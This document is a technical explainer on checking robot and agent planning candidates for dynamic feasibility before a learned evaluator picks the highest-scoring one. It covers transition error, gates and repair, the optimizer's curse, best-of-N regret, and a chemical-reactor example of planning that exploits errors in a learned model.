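# Checking candidate plans for dynamic feasibility before a learned evaluator ranks them

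## Candidate plans, dynamics and the check before scoring

Many robots, vehicles and simulated agents choose their actions by comparing candidate plans for the next few steps or seconds. A planner proposes a batch of plans, a learned evaluator scores each one, and the machine begins to carry out the plan with the highest score. Engineers fit the evaluator to recorded experience so that it estimates how well a course of events will turn out. Some candidates are impossible in the real system, such as a maze route that crosses a wall or a step that needs more force than the motors have. The training record contains only events that happened, so the evaluator has to extrapolate when it scores impossible plans, and it can give one of them the highest score in the batch.

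A plan is feasible if the real system can carry it out from its current state within its action limits and constraints. A feasibility check tests a candidate plan against the system's constraints and its dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows from a given state and action. It does not consider how desirable the outcome is.

### The planning loop

Control engineers know the general scheme as model predictive control. With a feasibility check in it, one round runs like this:

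1. The planner observes the current state.
2. It proposes N candidates, each H steps long. H is the horizon.
3. It checks the candidates for feasibility.
4. The evaluator scores them.
5. The machine executes the first action, or the first few, of the best candidate.
6. The planner observes the state that the machine has actually reached and starts again.

Many planners have no third step. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, call that version "generate-many, pick-one" and write the choice as

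$$i^* = \arg\max_i J(\tau^{(i)}), \qquad a_t = a_t^{(i^*)}$$

where $\tau^{(i)}$ is the i-th candidate, $J$ its score and $a_t$ the action to execute now. $J$ estimates the long-run payoff. No term in it measures whether the machine can take the plan's first steps from where it stands, and those are the only steps that the machine executes before it plans again. Replanning limits how long a bad plan can run, but the next round picks its winner in the same way.

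The score itself usually takes one of two forms. A reward-based planner adds up predicted rewards over the horizon and then an estimate of everything that comes after, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat r(z_{t+j}, a_{t+j}) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(z_{t+H})$$

Here $z$ is a predicted state, $\hat r$ the predicted reward, $\hat V$ a learned value function (often called a critic) and $\gamma$ a factor that gives later rewards less weight. A goal-reaching planner scores a plan only by its final state. For instance, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) has two objectives, one of which is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. The planner searches for the candidate that minimizes this distance.

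The predicted states come from a world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a system that predicts how the task-relevant parts of the world evolve, which in robotics means how they evolve under the robot's own actions. The definition excludes reward models and value functions, which summarise how useful a state is but don't describe how the world reaches it. Many world models work on latent states. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector, and a predictor computes the next vector from the current one and an action.

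Planners often use the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find good action sequences in a world model. CEM samples action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, runs each through the world model, keeps the few with the best scores (the elites), refits the distribution to them and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a close relative, randomly perturbs the current sequence and averages the perturbed sequences, with weights that fall exponentially as the score worsens. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a released CEM planner that draws 300 samples in each of 30 iterations and keeps 30 elites. It therefore scores 9,000 candidates before the machine moves. A feasibility check meant to run before scoring has to run inside every iteration, because only one plan is left after the last.

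Another problem with CEM is that the plan it returns may not be one it sampled. The planners that Tian and colleagues studied return the mean of the final distribution. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. The planner in *Progress-JEPA* (2026) scores the current mean alongside the samples in every iteration, but it refits the distribution once more after the last scoring and returns the new mean without scoring it.

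A diffusion planner, a generative model from the same family as image generators, instead starts from a random sequence and removes noise step by step until a whole trajectory remains. Each new random start yields another candidate. Engineers train the planner by adding noise to recorded trajectories and fitting its network to recover the originals.

### Action sequences and generated states

*Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) defines a CEM candidate as an action sequence together with its rollout (the states that the model predicts) and its cost. The machine can execute any sequence whose actions all lie within its limits, but the rollout may be wrong. The machine may also break a constraint that the rollout satisfies, for example by hitting a wall.

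*Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) describes a direct way to measure this kind of error. The experimenters execute each candidate in full from the same stored starting state, encode the resulting image and compare it with the predicted latent state. A robot at work can't do this, because it executes the first block of one sequence and cannot go back to try the others.

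Diffusion planners often generate states, and a list of states can be wrong in a more basic way. Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, call a sequence of states $s_0, \dots, s_H$ admissible if and only if there are allowed actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ such that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ at every step, where $f$ is the dynamics. Put differently, each state has to lie in the reachable set of the one before it:

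$$\mathcal R(s_t) = \{\, f(s_t, a) : a \in \mathcal A \,\}$$

with $\mathcal A$ the set of allowed actions. Denoising does not enforce this, and reachable sets are thin. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 12 state variables and 3 actions, so its possible next states form a set of at most three dimensions in a twelve-dimensional space. Over 100 trajectories, a diffusion model that generated only states missed the nearest reachable state by 0.11 per step. The measuring procedure had a precision of about 0.00007, so the miss was no artefact of measurement.

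Actions are admissible by definition, but Bouvier and colleagues point out that action sequences vary more and are less smooth than state sequences, which makes them harder to predict and leads to worse plans. Planners therefore differ in what they generate. According to *DPDP* (2026), Diffuser models states and actions together, while Decision Diffuser generates only states and leaves the actions to an inverse-dynamics model, a network that takes two successive states and returns an action that should lead from one to the other. Neither design guarantees feasibility. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, a model that generated states and actions together missed the reachable set by 0.31 per step. An inverse-dynamics network returns some action for any pair of states, including pairs that no action connects. Gao and colleagues note the same weakness in UniPi, which generates a video of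 the task as its plan and then extracts the actions. The video may show something physically unreachable, or the extraction may go wrong.

### One step of a point mass

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a point mass on a line. It is at position 0 m and moves at 1 m/s. The time step is 0.5 s, and the acceleration $a$ must stay between −2 and 2 m/s². With constant acceleration during the step, position and speed change as

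$$x' = x + 0.5\,v + 0.125\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.5\,a$$

Suppose a generator proposes three next states, and the evaluator rewards distance covered.

| Candidate | Next state | Acceleration needed | Transition error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 m, 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.5 m, 2 m/s | 2 m/s² for the speed, 8 m/s² for the position | 0.75 m | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 m, 5 m/s | 8 m/s² | 0 | 1.5 |

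The transition error is the distance between the next state in the plan and the next state that the dynamics give for the planned action. B's planned acceleration of 2 m/s² leads to a position of 0.75 m, but the plan gives 1.5 m. No single acceleration produces both B's planned speed and its planned position. C obeys the equations but needs four times the available acceleration. The evaluator gives B and C twice the score of A, although A is the only feasible candidate.

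In this single step the mistake happens to be harmless. If the machine executes B's acceleration, or C's acceleration reduced to the limit, it reaches 0.75 m and 2 m/s, just as it would have with A. The mistake causes harm when the rest of the plan depends on being at 1.5 m, or when the top-ranked candidate was chosen over one with a better real outcome.

### Five things to check

For a plan with both states and actions, the feasible set from the current state $s_0$ is

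$$\mathcal F(s_0) = \{ (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_H) : a_t \in \mathcal A,\; s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),\; g(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \}$$

where $g$ collects the constraints, for example the depth by which the machine would overlap a wall. A list of states alone belongs to the set if suitable actions exist. *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) writes the same thing as an intersection of the dynamically feasible trajectories with those that satisfy the constraints. In practice nobody has the true $f$ for a real robot, so every check approximates some part of this definition.

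Checking action limits takes the least computation. The planner compares each planned action with the permitted range, which catches C if the plan states its action or the checker works it out from the states. Action sequences can pass this test easily, and passing proves little about the rollout. Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the range found in the training data. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier iteration's plan had solved, both with and without clipping.

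Transition error catches B. Lu and colleagues compute it in latent space, averaged over the first $K$ steps of the plan:

$$E = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| f_\eta(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) - z_{t+k+1} \big\|_1$$

Here $f_\eta$ is a dynamics model learned from recorded transitions, and $K$ is much smaller than the horizon because only the early steps are about to happen. The check works for generated trajectories because their states come from a different model than $f_\eta$. It can't detect errors in a CEM candidate if $f_\eta$ is also the world model that produced the rollout, because the states then follow from the actions by construction and the measured error is zero however wrong the model is. In that case the check needs a second source of information. Tian and colleagues train a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, then compare them with the planned actions.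 Even a separate model may miss errors. Wang and colleagues warn of shared blindness, in which a verifier trained on the same data as the generator misses the same errors.

State constraints cover things such as walls, joint limits and other vehicles. Checking them requires a map or some other description of the surroundings, and checking only the planned states can be too coarse. At 2 m/s with a step of 0.5 s, the point mass moves one metre between consecutive states, so the check can miss a thin wall between them.

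A plan can pass all of these tests and still end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable. If there is a wall at 1.6 m, candidate A breaks no limit but is certain to hit the wall. It reaches 0.75 m at 2 m/s, and braking from that speed at 2 m/s² takes 1 m, so the mass cannot stop before 1.75 m. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls a state an inevitable collision state if every feasible path from it eventually passes through a forbidden state. Finding one safe path is enough to rule this out. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) requires that maximum braking from the last planned state bring the vehicle to a standstill without a collision. This test takes little computation, but it rejects states from which only a swerve would avoid a collision.

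Control theory has a more general version of this requirement, called recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution in the first round, it has one in every later round. Designers can ensure this by requiring the plan to end inside a control-invariant set, a set of permitted states in which suitable actions can keep the system forever. Such sets are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems, according to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023), and the guarantee assumes no disturbances or modelling errors. In a vehicle experiment in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024), the controller reached states with no feasible plan three times when it had no terminal constraint, and six times when the constraint came from a set computed for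 nominal vehicle parameters. It never did so with a set valid for all the parameter values considered. The counts are small, but they don't support the idea that a roughly correct terminal set is better than none.

The fifth kind of check tests only whether a candidate resembles the training data, so it needs neither a map nor a dynamics model. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) passes each predicted latent state through a network that tries to reconstruct it, and adds the reconstruction loss to the CEM cost, which penalises plans that pass through unfamiliar states. *CLAW* (2026), whose world model represents actions as learned vectors, replaces each sampled action vector with its nearest neighbour from a reference set before the world model evaluates the plan.

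Resemblance is only a proxy for feasibility, and it can fail in both directions. A feasible manoeuvre may be missing from the data. And if the data often show the point mass at 1.5 m moving at 2 m/s, B's next state looks ordinary even though the step to it is impossible. Tian and colleagues measured how well distance to the nearest training example separated plans that failed from plans that succeeded. On two tasks the AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one) was 0.47 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing. They tested only the last predicted state of plans that CEM had already optimised to look good, so distance could still work better on unoptimised candidates.

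### Gate, penalty and repair

A gate removes a failing candidate from the pool. This is straightforward for action limits and walls, but a gate on transition error needs some tolerance. The reachable set of the point mass is a line segment in the plane of positions and speeds, from (0.25 m, 0 m/s) to (0.75 m, 2 m/s). A generator with any noise in its output will miss that line practically every time, so a gate with no tolerance would leave the pool empty. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) calls the exact rule "brittle in practice" and instead scores trajectories by how likely they are under the dynamics, which allows two near misses to be compared. Lu and colleagues use a quota, keeping a fixed fraction of the candidates, those with the lowest $E$. A quota always leaves something to execute, but when every candidate is infeasible, it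 lets the least bad ones through.

A penalty lowers the score of a failing candidate but leaves it in the pool. The planner then maximises $J - \lambda E$, where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$. For the point mass, B scores $1.5 - 0.75\lambda$ against 0.75 for A, so B still wins whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. For any fixed $\lambda$, a failing candidate can still win if its original score is high enough. The penalty doesn't lower C's score at all, because C's transition error is zero, so the limit on acceleration is needed to reject it. Lu and colleagues use both a gate and a penalty. Their gate removes the worst candidates, and they choose among the rest by $J - \lambda E$.

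Repair changes an infeasible candidate into a nearby feasible one. Bouvier and colleagues do this by projecting the plan one step at a time. They apply the extreme allowed actions to the current state in a simulator, and use the region spanned by the resulting next states as an approximation of the reachable set. They then move the planned next state to the closest point in that region and start the following step from the corrected state. For the point mass, the extreme actions are −2 and 2 m/s², the region is the line segment above, and the closest point to both B and C is A (if the distance measure weights a metre and a metre per second equally). The order of operations matters more here than with a penalty, because repair changes the plan that received the score of 1.5. The evaluator therefore has to score plans after repair, or score them again if it ran first. In this example, all three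 candidates are then A, and each scores 0.75.

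## Why picking the top score favours the evaluator's errors

Training puts no limit on the scores an evaluator gives impossible plans. No recorded trajectory passes through a wall, so the training loss is the same whether the network scores wall-crossing routes very high or very low.

The planner picks the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the evaluator overrates it. An underrated plan tends to lose, and the machine never tries the plans that lose. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even if the errors across the whole pool average to zero, and every extra candidate adds another chance of a large positive error. The evaluator's errors would matter less if the planner picked at random, because it would then pick underrated plans about as often as overrated ones.

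Some algebra shows which errors count. Let $V_i$ be the value that plan $i$ would turn out to have if the machine tried to execute it, and write its score as $J_i = V_i + e_i$. If $w$ is the winner and $b$ the plan that is really best, then $J_w \ge J_b$, and so

$$V_b - V_w \le e_w - e_b$$

The loss from choosing the wrong plan can't exceed the difference between the evaluator's error on that plan and its error on the best one. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error shared by all candidates cancels out. An evaluator that overrates every plan by ten points still picks the best one. Errors that differ between candidates can change which plan it picks, and they are likely to differ between feasible and infeasible plans because the evaluator has data only on feasible ones.

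### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis. People who estimate the value of several options, take the estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. This gap, the expected disappointment, narrows as the true values move apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced most of the original figures for the gap, which a simulation error had made too small. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (first reported as 0.22),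 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07, and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time. The optimizer's curse is therefore mild when one option is clearly better than the rest. It is worse in a pool of nearly equal plans, although picking the wrong one there loses less value.

The gap widens slowly as the number of options grows. For $N$ independent standard normal errors, the expected maximum is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. The expected maximum itself is about 2.0 for 30 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

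Picking the top score doesn't by itself favour infeasible plans. If the evaluator's errors had the same distribution for all candidates, and infeasible plans were as good on average as feasible ones, infeasible plans would win in proportion to their share of the pool. For a small minority of infeasible plans to win most of the time, the errors must also spread more widely on those plans.

### A worked example

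Suppose that each candidate is infeasible with probability 5%, independently of the others. Feasible plans have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Infeasible plans also have normal scores with mean 0, but with standard deviation 3. The planner draws $N$ candidates and takes the highest score. With $p = 0.05$, the probability that the winner is infeasible is

$$P_N = N p \int f_{\text{inf}}(x)\, \big[(1-p)\,F_{\text{feas}}(x) + p\,F_{\text{inf}}(x)\big]^{N-1} dx$$

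where $f$ and $F$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the scores in each group. The integrand covers the case in which one infeasible candidate scores $x$ and the other $N-1$ candidates all score less. The table gives the result, along with three variations.

| N | Basic case | With a gate that removes 90% of infeasible plans | Infeasible scores: mean −3, s.d. 3 | Infeasible scores: mean −2, s.d. 1 |
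|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 15% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 64% | 10% | 16% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 51% | 61% | below 0.01% |

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for $N = 100$. The pool then has about 95 feasible plans, and the best of them scores about 2.5. That is less than one standard deviation above the mean for infeasible plans, so each infeasible plan has about a 20% chance of scoring higher. There are five infeasible plans on average, and the chance that at least one of them scores higher is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

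The gate helps a lot at $N = 100$ and much less at $N = 1{,}000$. In the larger pool it leaves five infeasible plans on average, as many as the pool of 100 contained without a gate. These compete with 950 feasible plans instead of 95, but that raises the best feasible score only from about 2.5 to 3.2. To bring the figure for 1,000 candidates down to about 7%, the gate would have to remove 99% of infeasible plans. A planner that samples more candidates therefore needs a more accurate check to keep that figure from rising. Tightening the threshold would remove more infeasible plans, but Lu and colleagues found that overly strict filtering also discards high-value plans and leaves the evaluator less variety to choose from. For a stress test in a maze, they raised their pool from the usual 50 candidates to 500 because infeasible plans are more likely to win in a larger pool.

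The last two columns show how much the result depends on the assumed scores. If infeasible plans score two points lower on average and their scores spread no more widely than those of feasible plans, picking the top score is enough to remove them, and adding candidates makes selection safer. An evaluator could behave like this by luck, or because its training pushed unfamiliar inputs towards low scores. In the column with mean −3 and standard deviation 3, the evaluator scores infeasible plans three points lower on average, but its scores for them vary widely. With ten candidates, the winner is infeasible less often than a random pick, so a test with ten candidates would suggest that the evaluator handles the problem. With 1,000 candidates, however, the winner is infeasible 61% of the time.

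The example also assumes that candidates are independent, whereas a real generator may repeat the same mistake throughout a batch or not make it at all. It also assumes that the gate's misses are unrelated to the score. If a gate tended to miss the plans that the evaluator overrates, it could remove 90% of infeasible plans and still rarely change which plan wins. An infeasible winner isn't always a bad outcome, though. The point mass that aimed for an unreachable position ended up where the feasible plan would have taken it.

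Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls less reliable estimates more strongly. If all estimates are equally reliable and every option has the same prior, the adjustment lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. In the example, it changes the winner. Suppose true values have standard deviation 1 in both groups, scores are exact for feasible plans, and independent errors raise the standard deviation of infeasible plans' scores to 3. The best estimate of an infeasible plan's value is then one ninth of its score, so 4.5 becomes 0.5. This correction requires identifying the infeasible plans, which a feasibility check does.

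### What theory adds about best-of-N

Researchers who work on language models call this kind of selection best-of-N. A model writes $N$ answers to a question, a learned reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The mathematics doesn't depend on the candidates being text. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret, which is how far the expected true reward falls short of that of a better generator chosen for comparison:

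$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\, C\, \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ is large if the actual generator rarely proposes what the better one would. The reward model's mean squared error on the actual generator's output is $\varepsilon^2$, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The fraction falls as $N$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate. The square root grows with $N$, because drawing $N$ candidates and keeping one can make any particular candidate up to $N$ times as likely as it was under the generator. A rare kind of plan that barely affects the average error can therefore make up most of the selected plans. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the square root is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 0.32 for 1,000.

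Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which best-of-N does lose this much (up to logarithmic factors), so the growth with $N$ isn't just a weakness of the proof. An intermediate value of $N$ is best, but practitioners may have no way to know it, especially for each individual problem. The proposed alternative picks a candidate at random, with a probability that depends on how far its score lies above a threshold. This limits how much selection can raise any candidate's probability, and the method's guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows.

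*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion than the earlier analysis. It finds that best-of-N is optimal for a well-chosen $N$ when success is measured by how often the chosen answer beats a reference answer, and the reward model's error by how often it misjudges a pair of typical answers. Performance still deteriorates when $N$ is too large, so the result doesn't justify a planner that keeps adding candidates. The error measure is also limited for planning, because a reward model can rank almost every typical pair correctly and be badly wrong about the few infeasible plans in a batch.

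The shape of the error distribution also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how true value changes as the required score rises. If the errors are light-tailed (extreme values are very rare, as in a normal distribution) and independent of the true value, then true value keeps rising, given some technical conditions. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value falls back to that of an unselected candidate. The worked example has light tails throughout, but it can still go wrong because the size of its errors depends on feasibility. If a plan's value also depends on feasibility, as it does when infeasible plans end in collisions, then errors and values are not independent and the light-tailed result doesn't apply.

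Best-of-N is limited to the candidates the generator proposes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that how easily it finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces one and on the number of draws. A flaw that appears in one candidate in 1,000 turns up in 1% of batches of ten and in 63% of batches of 1,000. CEM doesn't have this limit, because it moves its sampling distribution after every iteration.

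Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested the effect on a simulated robot. A policy used camera images and an instruction to propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A physics simulator ran each sequence for five control steps and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then corrupted the simulator in three ways, separately adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions, making the arm respond too weakly, and making it respond too strongly. They used an uncorrupted copy to measure how good the chosen actions really were.

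Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the corrupted scorers and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the corrupted scorers and to 4.5% with the accurate one. The extra candidates still helped on average, but the scorers' errors removed about half of the gain in completion and most of the gain in safety. Some tasks fared much worse. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the object positions were noisy, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 with five candidates to 0.196 with 75. The accurate scorer's score for those actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001, and the robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with the accurate scorer and 75 candidates. Khattar and colleagues chose such cases because they show the effect strongly,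 and each task had only ten episodes per setting.

They also tried choosing plans at random, with a preference for higher scores. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one percentage point.

### Does the check have to come first?

For a single pick from a fixed pool, checking candidates before scoring them gives the same result as checking them afterwards, provided that the check and the evaluator each judge every candidate on its own. Whether the planner checks first and then takes the highest score, or scores first and then goes down the ranking until a candidate passes, it gets the highest-scoring candidate that passes. This holds even if the check is inaccurate, because it gives each candidate the same verdict before and after scoring.

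An experiment by Khattar and colleagues gives an example of this. They considered a rule that discards every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the most progress. The ordinary rule, which weighs safety and progress together, sometimes picks an action that looks safe but isn't. In those cases the safety-first rule picks the same action, because it has the highest progress score among the actions that look safe. Filtering with noisy object positions let through more mistakes as the pool grew. On the same saved decisions, the number with an unsafe choice rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Preventing these choices would have required a check with different information, since moving the filter earlier or later would not have removed any of them.

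The order of checking and scoring starts to matter when scoring does more than rank a finished pool. A common case is a shortlist, where a planner might score 1,000 plans and pass only the top ten to a slow, careful check. In the worked example, about eight of those ten are infeasible on average. In about one round in five all ten are, so no plan passes the check, although the pool contained some 950 feasible plans. Making the shortlist longer or checking further down the ranking would solve this just as well as checking earlier.

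In CEM, the scores determine where the planner searches next. If the released planner from the previous section, with 300 samples and 30 elites per iteration, uses the scores from the worked example, infeasible plans make up 5% of the samples but about 16% of the elites, or about five out of 30. CEM then fits its next distribution to those elites, which may draw later samples towards the same error. A check on the final plan comes too late to undo this. The check has to come before CEM refits the distribution, but it can come after scoring. The planner can score all 300 samples, check them, and choose its elites from those that pass.

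A planner that averages candidates also has to check them before it averages, because it can't remove an infeasible candidate afterwards. Suppose MPPI averages 95 feasible sequences with standard normal scores and one infeasible sequence that scores 6. With exponential weights at a temperature of 1, the infeasible sequence gets about 72% of the total weight. The planner should check the result too, since a mean of feasible sequences can itself be infeasible.

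Infeasible plans can also distort normalised scores. Some designers divide scores by the range or standard deviation of the pool before combining them with other terms. Rescaling alone can't change which plan has the highest score. But an extreme score from one infeasible plan shrinks the differences between the other plans' rescaled scores, so a penalty or comfort term with a fixed weight counts for more. If the planner removes the infeasible plan after rescaling, the distortion stays in the remaining scores.

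Score gradients bring the evaluator's errors into the candidates themselves. Some planners adjust an action sequence step by step in the direction that improves its predicted score, and some diffusion planners do something similar while they remove noise. Liu and colleagues separate this direction into two parts for a planner that minimises a predicted cost. If the predicted cost is the true cost minus the model's optimism, $C_{\text{pred}} = C_{\text{true}} - \epsilon$, then

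$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \epsilon$$

Each gradient step can lower a plan's true cost, increase the evaluator's error in its favour, or do both, and the planner can't distinguish these cases. A small error can still have a steep gradient, so a model can be accurate enough to compare given plans but a poor guide for improving them. Wang and colleagues similarly note that learned simulators may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model ranked plans produced by long gradient search no better than chance. A feasibility check can reject infeasible plans after the search, but it can't supply feasible ones that the search never produced. Either the check has to influence the search, or the planner has to generate candidates without score gradients and use the evaluator only to rank them. Lu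 and colleagues cite several studies of diffusion planners in which ranking unguided samples worked better than guiding them.

Either order can be faster. Checking action limits takes almost no time, so doing it first saves scoring time if it removes many candidates. If the check is a detailed simulation and scoring takes one pass through a small network, it is faster to score first and check from the top of the ranking down. In the worked example, the planner would then need about two checks on average to find a feasible plan among 100 candidates and about eight among 1,000, while checking first would take 100 or 1,000 checks. In the method of Lu and colleagues, the learned check adds 6.8% to the planning time, so the order hardly affects speed.

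### One evaluator or two signals

A more basic objection to the separate check is that engineers could correct the evaluator instead. It makes these errors because its training data contained no infeasible plans. Engineers could execute the actions of such plans in a simulator, record what happens and train the evaluator on the results. An evaluator that predicted the true outcome of every plan would not need the check. It would also do better than the check, because it would keep an infeasible plan whose attempted execution ends well and reject a feasible plan that does not achieve the goal.

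Lu and colleagues argue against using one critic both to find high returns and to judge feasibility. Finding high returns requires extrapolating beyond the data, since the best plan may be better than anything on record, while judging feasibility requires caution about any departure from recorded dynamics. These requirements conflict when one network is trained for both, so Lu and colleagues leave the critic unchanged and measure transition error with a separate network. The improvement they report shows that their critic had not learned to judge feasibility. It doesn't show that no critic could, because they added the check to a critic with ordinary training and didn't compare it with one trained on executed infeasible plans.

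A more practical argument for two signals is that they need different data. A dynamics model can learn from any recorded transition, whatever the machine was trying to do, and it remains valid when the task changes. Infeasible examples for the dynamics model are also easy to make. Lu and colleagues pair recorded states with actions from other recordings, which produces transitions that mostly can't happen. But the return for such a transition is unknown. To train the evaluator on it, engineers have to invent a label, such as a very low score, or get one by running the actions in a sufficiently accurate simulator. Without such a simulator, the machine would have to try the bad plans itself.

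More training data doesn't remove the selection problem, because the retrained evaluator will still make errors, and a planner that takes the maximum over thousands of candidates will tend to pick plans the evaluator overrates. A separate check has the same problem, since it wrongly passes some infeasible plans. Using both helps to the extent that they fail on different plans, because an infeasible candidate is then selected only if the evaluator overrates it and the check passes it. If both networks learned from the same recordings and miss the same kinds of infeasible plan, the check adds less than its accuracy on typical plans would suggest.

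## A chemical reactor planned through a learned model

Choosing the plan with the best score can also exploit errors in a learned dynamics model, even if the score itself is exact. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues showed this on a simulated chemical reactor in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). They scored plans with a simple formula and learned only the dynamics, and the plan with the best predicted score still went badly wrong.

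The reactor comes from a process-control benchmark published in 1993. Substances A and C react in a single vessel to form the liquid product D. Three valves control two feeds and an outlet stream. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour as fast as possible while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kPa, at which the plant shuts down. The score measured how close the predicted production, pressure and composition came to their targets. The pressure target was 2,850 kPa.

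The training data came from the plant's ordinary control scheme, a set of PI controllers. A PI controller adjusts a valve according to the current deviation from a target and the deviation accumulated so far. Boney and colleagues gave the controllers random targets for about 500,000 steps of six minutes each, or nearly six years of operation. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the plant's ten measurements.

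The planner chose 300 settings for each valve, covering the next 30 hours. It started from the sequence the ordinary controllers would have used and improved it in 10,000 gradient steps. The resulting valve signals jumped abruptly. When the experimenters ran them in the simulator, the reactor departed far from the predicted course and violated the pressure limit. A check on the predicted pressure would have caught the violation only if the network had predicted it.

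The amount of data didn't prevent the failure, probably because all of it came from one control scheme and showed little about how the reactor responds when the valves move differently. The experimenters also ran the whole plan without taking new measurements. Replanning would have corrected some of the error, but Boney and colleagues point out that it can make exploitation worse, because each round continues optimising the previous round's solution.

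### Pulling plans towards familiar ones

Their remedy was to add a term to the objective that rewards resemblance to the recorded data:

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G + \alpha \sum_{\tau} \log p(x_\tau)$$

Here $G$ is the original score, $x_\tau$ is a short window of consecutive measurements and valve settings, $p$ is the probability density of such windows in the data, and $\alpha$ is a weight. For the reactor, each window covered five steps, or half an hour.

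A window contains 65 numbers, so estimating $p$ directly is difficult. Gradient search needs only the slope of $\log p$, however, and a denoising autoencoder can supply that. This is a network that receives a recorded window with random noise added and learns to output the clean window. If the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible denoiser is

$$g(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log \tilde p(x)$$

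where $\tilde p$ is the density of the noisy windows. The correction $g(x) - x$ therefore points towards more common data.

For example, suppose a single measurement has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the training noise has standard deviation 0.5. The best denoiser then multiplies its input by 0.8. It moves a value of 1 to 0.8 and a value of 3 to 2.4, so the more unusual value gets three times the correction.

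In practice, Boney and colleagues subtracted the squared correction from the score:

$$G - \alpha \sum_{\tau} \| g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \|^2$$

If the optimiser treats $g(x_\tau)$ as a constant when computing the gradient, this term pulls each window in the direction of its correction. They found no benefit in treating it as a constant and also let the gradient pass through the network.

The two versions can behave differently, though, because the squared correction measures the slope of the log-density rather than the density. Halfway between two equally common clusters of data, the slope is zero even if almost no data lie there. The version with $g$ held constant pushes a plan away from that point towards one of the clusters. The version that Boney and colleagues used has its minimum there, so it can attract a plan to a region with little data. They argue that a planner won't exploit the autoencoder's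 errors because the network models the gradient of the log-density, but this argument fits the version with $g$ held constant better than the one they used.

With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the ordinary controllers, and the predictions stayed close to the reactor's actual behavior. The evidence is limited to curves for one task, so it doesn't show how reliably the method would work for other production changes.

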